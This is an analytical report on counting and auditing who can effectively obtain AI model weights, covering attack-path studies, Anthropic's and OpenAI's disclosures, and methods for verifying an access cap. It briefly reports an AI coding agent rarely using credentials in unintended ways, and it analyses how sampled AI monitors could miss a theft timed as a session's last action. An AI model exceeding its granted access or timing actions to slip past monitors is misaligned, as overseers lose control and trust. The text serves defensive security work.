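BloodHound made it easy to measure the inbound exposure of domain administrators in Microsoft's Active Directory. Many companies use Active Directory to manage their accounts and computers, which it groups into domains. A domain administrator controls everything in the domain, so an attacker who becomes one can usually do what they set out to do.

In *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, Robbins and Vazarkar (2016) presented BloodHound at the hacker conference DEF CON with their colleague Will Schroeder. They were penetration testers, whom companies pay to break in and report how they did it. They call access gained through a chain of administrator rights "derivative admin".

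Testers already knew how to exploit such chains, but they had to find them by hand. In SpecterOps' podcast *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), Schroeder recalls spending days or weeks putting together a route of eight or ten steps. The team could find a handful of routes this way, but never all of them. Robbins eventually described the problem to a friend, who explained that it was elementary graph theory. The first version of BloodHound had only three types of node and three types of edge, but Robbins says in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that the program finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks.

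BloodHound is free, so any company that uses Active Directory can find out how many of its users could become domain administrator. Companies have good reason to keep the answer private, because the data would show an attacker how to break in. Dunagan and colleagues analyzed only one organization in detail for the same reason.

SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025) comes closest to giving both a direct count and a reachable count. Its example is ESXi, VMware software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. When a company connected ESXi to its domain, the software automatically gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins". This group often has only a few direct members, all IT administrators. But in several companies, SpecterOps found that misconfigured or inherited permissions put the group within reach of thousands of users. Some routes started from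 groups as broad as Authenticated Users, which covers practically everyone who can log in.

A few members against thousands of users would be a ratio of several hundred to one, far larger than the invented firm's 12 against 59. But SpecterOps gives no exact counts for these companies and presumably chose the example because it is striking. It also sells a paid version of BloodHound, so it profits when companies worry about indirect access.

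Cyber Defense Magazine reports that, on average, over 70% of the users in an Active Directory domain have at least one route to Tier Zero, the accounts and systems that control everything else. In a domain with 5,000 users, that would be more than 3,500 users. The figure measures the right thing, but it appears as one item in a list of facts about Active Directory, so it deserves much less weight than Heat-ray's results, whose method the researchers explain in full.

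Companies can apparently close much of the gap once they see it. SpecterOps reports that its customers often cut their Tier Zero exposure by more than 30% in the first 30 days, and that one had eliminated every route six months after the product's launch. But a 30% cut would still leave 2,450 of 3,500 people with a route.

### Counting routes instead of people

Some measurements count attack paths, and the number of paths can be very different from the number of people who can use them. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found an average of 351 attack paths per organization. All 351 could start from one badly configured server, or a single path could start from a group that includes the whole staff.

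The number of routes also grows much faster than the number of people. SpecterOps illustrates this with cities that all have roads to one another. There are six ways to visit three cities once each, and 3,628,800 ways to visit ten. If the ten cities were employees' accounts, the effective count could never exceed ten. A developer that reported removing a million routes might not have lowered its effective count, because each person needs only one remaining route to obtain the weights.

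Microsoft also reports that 88% of the customers testing its exposure management product had a route to at least one critical asset. This suggests that indirect access is common, but it doesn't show how many people had it at any of those companies. The figure also covers only customers who were trying out a product that Microsoft was selling to find such routes.

### Permissions that nobody uses

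Cloud studies more often compare the permissions a company has granted with those its staff and software use. Kazdagli and colleagues studied eight organizations in 2022 and found between 1.4 and 29.9 times as many permission links as links that anyone had used. The median organization had granted about five times as much access as it used. All three researchers were affiliated with Symmetry Systems, a security company.

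Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 risk assessments, found a much larger difference. Identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and over 60% had used none in the previous 90 days. More than half were "super admins", with access to every permission and resource. A year later, Microsoft reported that identities used 2% of their permissions. Both reports promote Microsoft's own permission management product.

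The 1% figure may overstate the problem, because it depends heavily on how finely cloud providers divide up their permissions and how many people have very broad roles. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so an administrator who had all of them and used 400 in a varied job would be using only 1%.

The share of super admins matters more for weights, because someone with full control of the cloud account that stores the weights can usually read them or grant themselves permission to do so. SpecterOps' *Trends in Identity APM 2026* (2026) cites Entro Labs research that found just over 5.5% of machine identities in Amazon's cloud were full administrators, although the figure reached 18% at some organizations. Microsoft's estimate of more than half isn't directly comparable, because it covers three clouds and includes people, but a nearly tenfold difference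 is still a reason not to apply either figure to an AI developer.

### Machine identities per person

Machine identities far outnumber human ones, but estimates of the ratio vary. Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 reports both give a ratio of ten to one. The 2024 report also gives totals of 174.3 million machine identities and 34.5 million human ones, or about five to one. Both ratios could be right if ten to one is an average across companies, since the report puts the ratio at 50 to one for small and medium-sized businesses. In 2025, SpecterOps cited industry estimates of 20 to one.

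The newest figure, from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), is much higher, at an average of 109 machine identities per person, including 79 AI agents. The ratio was 82 to one a year earlier, according to the company's *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1*. Palo Alto Networks sells identity security products, and the 2026 figures come from a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers rather than scans of their systems.

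If 79 of the 109 machine identities per employee are agents, only 30 are service accounts, certificates and other machine identities. Unless agents already made up most of the previous year's 82, either the number of other machine identities per employee fell sharply or respondents changed what they count as an agent. The survey is better evidence that security managers see the number of agents growing than that a typical company has 79 agents per employee.

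Even an accurate ratio of machine identities to staff wouldn't give the effective count. At 109 to one, the invented firm's 1,000 staff would have 109,000 machine identities, but if only the training service and the build pipeline could reach the weights, the effective count would include just two of them. At that ratio, an auditor can't check every machine identity by hand, and a cap that covers only people could leave out most of a company's principals.

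### Unused, excessive and reachable

Transitive reach, meaning everything a principal can get to through a chain of rights, measures the gap between the nominal and effective counts. Unused permissions and excessive permissions do not, although reports on cloud security often treat all three as the same problem.

| Quantity | What it compares | Example at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Unused permissions | Rights granted and rights used | A listed researcher who hasn't opened the weights for a year |
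| Excessive permissions | Rights granted and rights the job requires | A developer who can read old marketing files |
| Transitive reach | Rights granted and everything they lead to | A help-desk employee who can take over an identity administrator's account |

The researcher is already on the authorized list, so her unused permission doesn't add to the gap. The developer has access to marketing files he doesn't need, but that access doesn't help him obtain the weights. The help-desk employee may need all her permissions and use them every week, yet she is one of the 47 people missing from the list.

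Removing unused or excessive permissions can still lower the effective count if some of them are on a route to the weights. Most security weaknesses apparently aren't on a route to anything important. Cyentia Institute and XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023) analyzed more than 60 million exposures, including software flaws and badly set permissions. The Cyentia Institute reports that three quarters never led to a critical asset, and that fixing the 2% at choke points would have closed almost every route. The data came from XM Cyber, which sells software for finding these routes.

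Surveys about excessive access can also mislead when they count respondents rather than the people who have too much access. Palo Alto Networks reports that 96% of respondents say people in their organization have access far beyond what their roles require. That percentage would be the same whether ten employees or ten thousand at each company had too much access.

Zero Networks' *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026) found that 80% of servers at 312 organizations accept connections from anywhere on the internal network. Zero Networks sells products that block such connections. An attacker who can connect to a server still needs a password, a stolen authentication ticket or a software flaw to get in.

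The best cloud evidence on transitive reach is still the CloudLens count of 507 users, though many of them needed no chain at all.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of these organizations is known to be a frontier AI developer, and none of the samples is random. Most of the companies in the vendors' data had bought or were trying a security product. Their security may be worse than average, if they wanted help because it was weak, or better, if they take security seriously. Heat-ray avoids this bias but covers a single organization in 2007.

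Office networks also differ from the systems that store weights. A training cluster may not use Active Directory, and its engineers may never log in to one another's machines as administrators. If a developer keeps its weights on an isolated network, as RAND proposes for SL3, becoming a domain administrator on the office network wouldn't be enough to copy them.

How much this separation helps depends on whether someone who controls an office account can also take over an account on the cluster. At most companies, office and cloud systems seem to be connected. The Cyentia Institute and XM Cyber found routes from the office network into the cloud at 71% of firms. SpecterOps reports that every environment it analyzed in 2024 synchronized privileged roles between directories, and that 70% did so for their most powerful roles. If an AI developer had the same arrangement, attackers could take over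 its cluster administrators' accounts through the office help desk, even if the cluster itself were well guarded.

Companies have also found it hard to keep administrators separate from everyone else. Microsoft published a model for doing this in 2014. SpecterOps says organizations spent years and millions of dollars on it, mostly without success, because they couldn't see whether they had done it right. SpecterOps has an interest in saying so, since it sells a way to check. But Heat-ray supports the same point, because each group's rights seemed reasonable to whoever granted them, and the danger appeared only when the researchers looked at all the rights together.

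It would be a mistake to multiply the number of people on a developer's authorized list by a ratio from these studies. A company that keeps its weights on a separate system with a few administrators could have an effective count close to its nominal count. Another with the same list could have a much higher effective count because it lets its whole engineering staff start jobs as the training service. Gaps probably form in the same ways at AI developers as in the organizations studied, through large groups, shared service accounts, powerful scripts and people who can reset other people's credentials.

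None of these studies gives an effective count for a frontier model's weights. The calculation should be manageable for a developer, since Heat-ray analyzed 4.5 million edges on a single server. Collecting the records is harder. The organization in that study relied on three data collection systems that had taken several person-years to build and covered only logins, groups and administrator rights.

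## What AI developers have disclosed about access to their weights

An AI developer has permission records that outside researchers lack, so it could count the people who can actually obtain its weights and publish the number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has instead published a definition of the people its security isn't designed to stop. In 2025 a critic argued publicly with two people from the company about whom that definition covers. The critic estimated that it covers 50 to 100 people on one reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on another.

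### The insiders Anthropic doesn't claim to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Until Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the policy required the company's more dangerous models to meet a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), part of which concerns theft of weights. In version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees.

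A footnote excludes many of those employees from Anthropic's standard. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders, defined as those without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process the weights. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access, or any insider whom a state has compromised. Despite the name, an insider does not need any particular skill to count as sophisticated.

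The footnote covers people who can request access as well as people who have it, so the size of the excluded group depends on who may make a request. The group could be small if only forty named researchers may ask, or it could include the whole engineering staff if any engineer may, though most of them may never have touched the weights. Anthropic gives no figure. The two definitions also overlap, since an engineer who has no access today but could request it fits both, and on a literal reading Anthropic both promises to guard against her and puts her out of scope.

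The excluded group also differs from the effective count. At the invented firm, 59 people can each obtain the weights by acting alone. Of these, the 12 listed researchers and 34 unlisted cluster engineers would be sophisticated insiders because they can use systems that process the weights. The other 13, five identity administrators and eight help-desk staff, have no rights on those systems and can reach the weights only indirectly. They would be basic insiders if they couldn't request access, and a firm with Anthropic's policy would then be promising to stop them.

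Before May 2025, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic called the change a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two dangers that triggered the standard. It said that help with biological and chemical weapons is most dangerous when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) is more likely than theft to cause this. It said the danger from AI that automates research comes mainly from sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require stealing anything. Anthropic added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't much affect the risk. Those employees are close to the group an effective count would cover, but Anthropic didn't say how many there were.

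The argument about weapons is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one theft would then give everyone an unguarded model. The timing of the change also drew criticism. Anthropic made it in the same month that it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard, as it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). One online critic thought such a late change suggested that the company had not been meeting the old wording. This is a suspicion, and Anthropic could equally have noticed that the promise was unrealistic just before it took effect.

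### A charge about the cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* there in November 2025. "RSP" is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka argued that a model's weights can be no safer than the companies whose computers run it:

1. Anthropic promises to withstand corporate espionage teams, and nothing in the policy exempts teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
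2. Claude is available in many regions of these companies' clouds, so copies of the weights probably sit in many of their ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. It could alter access logs, for example, or divert a new installation to a different machine.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights. Anthropic had itself published a paper on safeguards against this, and Habryka said most of them were not yet standard in data centers.

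The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Habryka considered whether these might include the cloud companies but thought they did not, because this theft would need no previously unknown software flaw and because far more than ten organizations are as capable as Amazon or Google.

Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't keeping a specific promise. He didn't call its choice reckless. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

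Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including in the cloud, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the May revision answered the concern. The replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same protections everywhere without claiming that they stop every attacker. However, only the second reply addresses an order from a cloud company's executives.

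Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that this attack was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve the theft. With models at this level, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, so he thought stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough. He also understood "insider" to include people outside Anthropic who have authorized access, citing a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

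Habryka thought "insider" meant employees, or at most contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and thought Karnofsky's reading was idiosyncratic. Someone in the thread searched RAND's 2024 report and found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." implies that others may count too, although the report nearly always discusses employees.

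### Permission to use the weights and access to the machines

Habryka estimated that, on Karnofsky's reading, there would be 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders. Habryka and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at other companies, and that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights.

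Habryka replied that authorization was irrelevant, because a security policy has to assume that thieves will act without it. He wanted to know how many people have, as the footnote puts it, physical or digital access to machines that process the weights. He said data center executives can more or less walk up to those machines and can probably log in to accounts on them.

Karnofsky's and Habryka's figures could both be right, because the two men were counting different people. Karnofsky's is a nominal count that includes the partner companies, and Habryka's is a count of people who can get at the machines. Neither is an effective count. A technician who can touch a server may have no way to get the weights out of it, and the thieves in Habryka's scenario need an executive to get them past supervision. Many of his 2,000 to 3,000 people would therefore belong only in a count of coalitions.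 Karnofsky likewise said of his own group that people may have authorized access to something and still be unable to carry it away. Neither man cited records, so both figures are guesses.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had been equating sophisticated insiders with authorized people. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the footnote referred to systems instead. His clarification makes the excluded group much smaller, but it revives Habryka's original charge. If a cloud employee with physical access but no authorization isn't a sophisticated insider, then Anthropic has promised to stop that employee. Karnofsky's impression was that the company could, though he said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

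Another commenter defended the cloud providers by pointing out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gap in that design. Habryka replied that attackers with physical access to the hardware have a long record of breaking such protections.

For an effective count, this technical question matters more than the meaning of "insider" because it determines whether the access graph needs an edge from control of a machine to the weights in its memory. If it does, an auditor has to count data center staff at three other companies, at least as members of coalitions. Otherwise, the auditor can leave most of them out, whether or not Anthropic calls them insiders.

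### What replaced the definition in 2026

During the argument, Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording, but also that the policy was probably too detailed. He later advocated for the February 2026 rewrite, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular Risk Reports, and the definition of insiders moved into the first of these.

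In the main text of that February report, Anthropic excludes from scope both sophisticated insiders and insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights. The main text doesn't mention people who can request access, but a footnote elsewhere in the report still defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access "or can request time-limited access." The exclusion was therefore as broad as before, although someone who read only the main text would think it narrower.

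The definition also leaves open whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. The company still listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against and still offered Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so Habryka could have made the same argument about the new wording.

Anthropic changed its reason for excluding these insiders. In 2025 it said the risks didn't warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it said that stopping them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." The later disclosure is more useful because outsiders can learn from it that an employee with access might well succeed in stealing the weights.

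Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, no longer defines sophisticated insiders. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to describe any changes in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Outsiders now have to check each new report to find out whom the company claims its protections stop.

The July policy also recommends a much stronger standard for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, couldn't use it to help cause a catastrophe. Under the recommendation, companies that join a credible safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined, the recommendation wouldn't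 cover Habryka's scenario either.

Anthropic promises in the policy to show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. That minimum is for readers of the reports and is unrelated to how many people can obtain the weights.

### Approval and copying at Anthropic

The February report lists ten security controls. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and RAND and the draft SL5 standard also recommend versions of this control. Other controls keep weights from being written to storage outside the company's security perimeter and limit how fast data can leave sensitive environments. Only Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

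The approval rule lowers the effective count by an amount that depends on what the second employee approves. RAND's SL3 rule covers each official copy, whereas Anthropic describes approval of access requests. A researcher could get an access request approved for a legitimate reason and later decide to steal the weights, without needing further approval. She would then have effective access unless the limits on storage and outgoing data stopped her.

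Anthropic doesn't say how many people have approved access, who may approve a request, or who can change the approval system. It redacted part of its description of this control for public safety, and some of this information might help a thief. A headcount seems less dangerous to publish than the names of approvers or the details of the software.

The controls on storage and outgoing data reveal more about effective access because they apply to everyone, whether or not they are on a list. An unlisted engineer who ran a job with access to the weights would still have to get several terabytes past them. The description explains how the controls should work but gives no measured result, such as how long a test team took to get a model out. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting."

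In 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling companies gained unapproved access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic had not noticed it before an outside tip in April. The company then cut off access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes.

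The contractors could only query the models, and nobody took any weights, but a list of people approved to use Mythos Preview would have been wrong for about two weeks. The incident is weak evidence about weights, since Anthropic presumably guards them more closely than its API keys, but it is better evidence that a developer can be unaware of a route into its own systems.

### OpenAI's shared code

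Most information about OpenAI comes from a dispute over its code. After the company found a recording device in a conference room in October 2026, Reuters examined its security record in a story that AsiaOne published as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository and had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

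OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository doesn't contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

These statements are compatible, because the sources were describing who can read code and OpenAI was describing where it keeps the weights. OpenAI's answer rules out the simplest way to obtain the weights, which is for an engineer to copy them from the shared repository.

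Anyone who can change code that runs under an account with access to the weights could still reach them indirectly. In its reply, as Reuters reported it, OpenAI did not say whether the repository holds such code or how many people can approve changes to it.

Permission to read code can also help a thief find a route to the weights, because code often shows which accounts a program uses and where it stores its files. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred attackers, but an AI agent can now search through it. This makes theft more likely by each person who has a route, but it doesn't add anyone to the effective count, because a route exists whether or not anyone has found it.

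Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, had taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

Sorting the two companies' statements by the kind of access they describe shows how little of an effective count is public:

| Statement | What it describes |
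|---|---|
| A second employee approves requests for access to the weights (Anthropic) | Nominal access, with no number |
| Thousands of people at partners do not have authorized access (Karnofsky) | Nominal access, with a rough upper limit |
| A "relatively small number of employees" might be capable of theft (Anthropic) | Effective access, with no number |
| Controls limit outgoing data and where weights can be stored (Anthropic) | Effective access, with no test results |
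| Sensitive work is in repositories with strict access controls (OpenAI) | Nominal access, with no number |
| The shared repository doesn't contain the weights (OpenAI) | Where the weights are, not who can obtain them |

### Agents inside the company

Anthropic's July policy treats AI systems as possible insiders. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)." The policy does not give the number of AI systems with access to model weights or anything else.

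The February report has more detail on how employees use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users usually have to confirm a command that isn't on their approved list before the agent runs it. But most users let it change code and run simple commands without asking, and Anthropic says the human reviews appear weak because almost every command is harmless. Employees also increasingly run agents autonomously. Some work in sandboxes (restricted environments), while small prototypes occasionally run in an employee's own development environment without further supervision, though usually with restricted tools.

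Anthropic doesn't specify in this description which credentials the agents hold or whether any of them can access the weights. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used authentication credentials in ways the user hadn't intended, so some agents evidently have access to credentials. An outsider can't tell whether to count an agent as its user or as a separate principal, so even a complete list of the employees with access wouldn't show how many agents to add to the count.

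Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents. For more than 90% of employees, a second AI model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Each check also covered everything the agent had done earlier in the session. If one action in ten is checked at random, the monitor has about an 88% chance of checking a theft that is followed by 19 more actions, but a 10% chance if the theft is the session's last action. In a test on 187 simulated attacks, the monitor recognized 91% of those it checked.

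These checks happen after the agent has acted, so they can reveal a theft but don't reduce the number of agents able to commit one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's later report, notes that in August this kind of monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. An unmonitored agent would be most likely to find a route to the weights on those clusters.

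## Whether a cap on weight access can be verified

Outsiders can't check Anthropic or OpenAI against a cap today, because neither company has published a count. If a developer did report that, say, 17 people can obtain its weights, an auditor would need to know exactly what the developer had counted and have enough access to its systems to repeat the count.

### What a checkable cap specifies

RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights leaves several choices open. For two auditors to apply a cap in the same way, it has to specify:

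- the kind of access, such as taking away a usable copy or running code on the weights
- whether it covers only people or also machines and AI agents
- the largest coalition it covers
- which copies of the weights it covers, including backups, checkpoints and copies at cloud providers
- whether the limit applies on the day of the audit or throughout a period

The result at the invented firm depends heavily on these choices. Suppose the firm made the two changes in June that cut its effective count from 59 people to 17, and nobody has joined or left this year.

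| What the cap of 20 covers | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People on the authorized list | 12 | Passes |
| People who can obtain usable weights alone today | 17 | Passes |
| People and machines that can do so | 19 | Passes |
| People who can take a copy alone today, even an encrypted one | 20 | Passes |
| People who could obtain usable weights alone at any time this year | 59 | Fails |
| People who can obtain usable weights today, alone or with one accomplice | 174 | Fails |

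Leaving out some copies can also hide a failure. If a researcher left an unencrypted checkpoint on a server that 30 people outside the 17 can log in to, 47 people can each obtain the weights without help.

A workable cap might read, "No more than 20 people may be able, acting alone, to take away a usable copy of the weights from any location at any time during the year." The developer could report machines and pairs of people separately, with no limit on either.

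A single limit that covered both individuals and pairs could discourage two-person rules. It could pass a firm where 20 people can each copy the weights alone but fail one where any two of 40 people can copy them together. Yet under the earlier assumption that each person independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised each year, the yearly chance that an attacker compromises enough people to copy the weights is 9.5% at the first firm and 1.7% at the second.

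### Repeating the count

An auditor should take records directly from the systems that control access, through a read-only account, rather than from a spreadsheet the developer has prepared. The obvious systems to start with are the identity system, which holds accounts and groups; the storage system, which holds permissions to read files; the key system, which holds permissions to decrypt them; and the code repository, which holds permissions to change software. A developer at SL2 should have much of this information ready, because RAND expects the developer's security team to track which people, devices, services, roles and processes can access which resources.

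At the invented firm, those four exports would omit the cluster and help desk systems, which record the rights that the two changes removed. An auditor with only the four exports would count 17 people, the 12 researchers and five identity administrators, whether or not the firm had made the changes. The auditor therefore needs an export from every system that can start a program, change an account or release a file.

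Comparing the exports can reveal missing records. Every account in a storage policy should appear in the identity system, every service account should have an owner, and every personal account should match somebody on the staff or contractor list.

The auditor then rebuilds the graph with different software from the developer's and compares the names as well as the totals. If a person appears in only one graph, someone has to try that person's route to the weights to find out which graph is right.

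The auditor needs to check more than who has permission to edit code, because the software running on a server may differ from the code in the repository. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently comparing the running copies with it. An auditor can repeat that comparison to check that an output limit in the code is in force.

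Two-person approval also needs testing. RAND warns that people may get around it by using a feature that forces a change through, editing files directly instead of through the usual tools, or exploiting a flaw. If the invented firm's repository had a "force" option that all 150 developers could use, each of them could change the training service's code alone, and the effective count would rise from 17 to 167.

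### Looking for copies and testing accounts

The graph covers only the copies of the weights that the auditor knows about, so the auditor has to search for others. The auditor can compute digital fingerprints of blocks of the weights and look for matching blocks on the company's disks. This finds exact copies, even renamed ones, but misses copies that have been compressed, encrypted or trained further. To find those, the auditor can ask the owners of large amounts of stored data what the data is.

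Logs can also help verify a cap. RAND's SL1 includes a record of which account accessed the weights and when, and SL2 includes records of all sensitive interactions, stored in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. For each account that read the whole file, the auditor can trace where the data went. But the logs may not show copies made before logging began or copies made from another unlisted copy.

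The last step is to test accounts that should have no route to the weights. A tester receives the same rights as an employee who has no route in the graph, then tries to obtain a dummy file with the same protections as the weights, so that the test doesn't expose the real model.

At SL2, RAND already requires a penetration test, in which an accredited outside organization reviews and attacks the system before the developer considers it secure. In an ordinary test, the testers can stop after finding a few ways in. To check a cap, they also have to record which accounts they tried without success.

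### Proving a breach and proving compliance

To prove that a developer has broken a cap of 20, an auditor needs to confirm that 21 people have routes to the weights. The rest of the graph can be incomplete, because further routes could only raise the count. Before the invented firm's changes, the cluster's settings and one successful test job would have been enough, since all 40 cluster engineers had the same right to start jobs. An employee could have proved the breach to a regulator without the firm's cooperation.

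Compliance is harder to prove because the auditor has to show that nobody else can obtain the weights. A single overlooked permission could add dozens of people to the count. The firm clearly complies only if the higher of the two counts described earlier, which includes everyone the auditor can't rule out, is 20 or less.

If the auditor confirms that 17 people have a route to the weights and can't rule out another nine, the count could be anywhere from 17 to 26. A regulator could apply the cap to the higher number. The firm would then have to produce evidence about the nine people or remove the doubtful rights, which would give it a reason to keep its permissions simple enough to audit.

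### What clean tests can establish

Random tests can show how many people the graph might have missed. After the changes, the invented firm's graph finds 17 people, leaving 983. Suppose that k of those 983 actually have a route, and that a test always finds a route if one exists. If the auditor tests n people at random, the chance that every test comes out clean is

(983 − n)/983 × (982 − n)/982 × (981 − n)/981 × …, with k factors in all.

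The chance that all 300 tests come back clean is 5.4% if eight people have a hidden route and 3.7% if nine do. An auditor who gets 300 clean results can therefore rule out nine or more such people at 95% confidence, but not eight. Eight plus the 17 known people would make 25, so the tests can't establish that the firm meets a cap of 20.

| Clean tests | Hidden people who may remain | Highest total not ruled out | Chance of missing all of four hidden people |
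|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 44 | 65% |
| 300 | 8 | 25 | 23% |
| 518 | 3 | 20 | 5% |

The firm breaks the cap if four hidden people have a route to the weights, because they would raise the count from 17 to 21. Ruling that out takes clean tests on 518 people, more than half the staff. At one day per test, a single tester would need over two years.

Imperfect tests increase the number needed. If each test has an 80% chance of finding an existing route, the auditor needs about 650 tests. If the chance is 50%, even testing all 983 people once isn't enough, because four hidden people would all escape detection about 6% of the time. These figures assume that the tests fail independently. If all four people have the same kind of route and the testers have never heard of it, testing more people won't reveal it.

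Random testing is much better at catching large omissions. If the graph had left out the 34 unlisted engineers, the chance that 300 random tests would miss all of them would be less than one in 100,000. So 300 tests will probably reveal whether the auditor forgot a whole system, but they can't reliably distinguish 20 people from 21.

An auditor can save work by grouping people whose recorded rights are identical and testing one person from each group. If the records are accurate, the result applies to the whole group, except for personal differences the records omit, such as a reused password or a forgotten copy of the weights. Administrators and people who recently changed teams may be worth testing individually, since they are more likely to have unusual access.

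Random testing is of little use for checking pairs of people. The 983 people form 482,653 pairs, so if only one pair could obtain the weights, 5,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of including that pair. A claim about pairs therefore has to rely almost entirely on the graph.

### Keeping the graph secret

A detailed access graph would help a thief decide whom to bribe and which account to attack. This is a good reason not to publish it, but an auditor can examine it at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and leave with only the results. The public report could give the count, the exact wording of the cap, the period and systems covered, and any assumptions.

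The developer could also replace employees' names with codes, as long as the auditor can tell when several accounts belong to one person. Hiding more than that makes the count less reliable, as Hu and Khurshid found when their tool had to work from a partial view.

For a cap that applies throughout a year, the auditor needs confidence that nobody has altered old records. The developer could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's export without handing over the export. At the end of the year, the auditor could recompute the fingerprints on site and compare them with the originals. This would reveal any later change to the records, but it wouldn't show that they were complete when the developer made them.

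### Gaming the number

A developer could lower its count without making the weights safer. It could put thirty people behind one shared login, or move engineers to a contractor and stop counting them as staff. The cap should therefore count people, whoever employs them. RAND's ban on shared accounts makes people easier to count, but the auditor still has to check login records for several people using one account.

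Temporary access is harder to handle because it is often good practice, so even an honest developer's count will rise and fall. A dishonest developer could withdraw access the day before an audit and restore it the day after. Counting everyone who could obtain the weights at any point in the year prevents this, though it also includes people who needed access for only an afternoon. A developer that finds this too strict could ask for a higher yearly cap, which would be better than relying on a low count from a single day.

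Two-person rules can also bring the effective count to zero on paper, even if the second person approves every request without reading it. An auditor can check for this by looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse, or by submitting a few requests that a careful reviewer should reject. If the reviewers approve them all, the auditor should count the people whose requests they review as able to act alone.

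### Access outside the developer's records

The developer's exports don't show what a cloud provider's technician can do or who has a key to the server room. An auditor can report the count with an explicit assumption, such as "17 people, assuming that no employee of the cloud provider can read weights from a running server." Habryka and Karnofsky could accept that count and still disagree about whether the assumption is true.

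The auditor can replace some assumptions with records. At SL3, RAND requires at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the data center's machines. If the locks use electronic badges, the badge system will show who can open them. To count a cloud provider's administrators, the auditor would need the provider's records, which the developer may have no right to demand.

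Developers shouldn't choose their own assumptions, because a firm could assume that its help desk never resets an administrator's password. A regulator could publish a short list of permitted assumptions and require evidence for everything else.

### Better barriers instead of fewer people

Limiting the number of people with access may also be the wrong priority. If hardware never released the weights in usable form, a thousand people could run jobs on it without being able to steal the model. RAND's SL3 interfaces aim for something similar in software. The most important people to track would then be those who can change these protections, control their keys or approve official copies of the weights.

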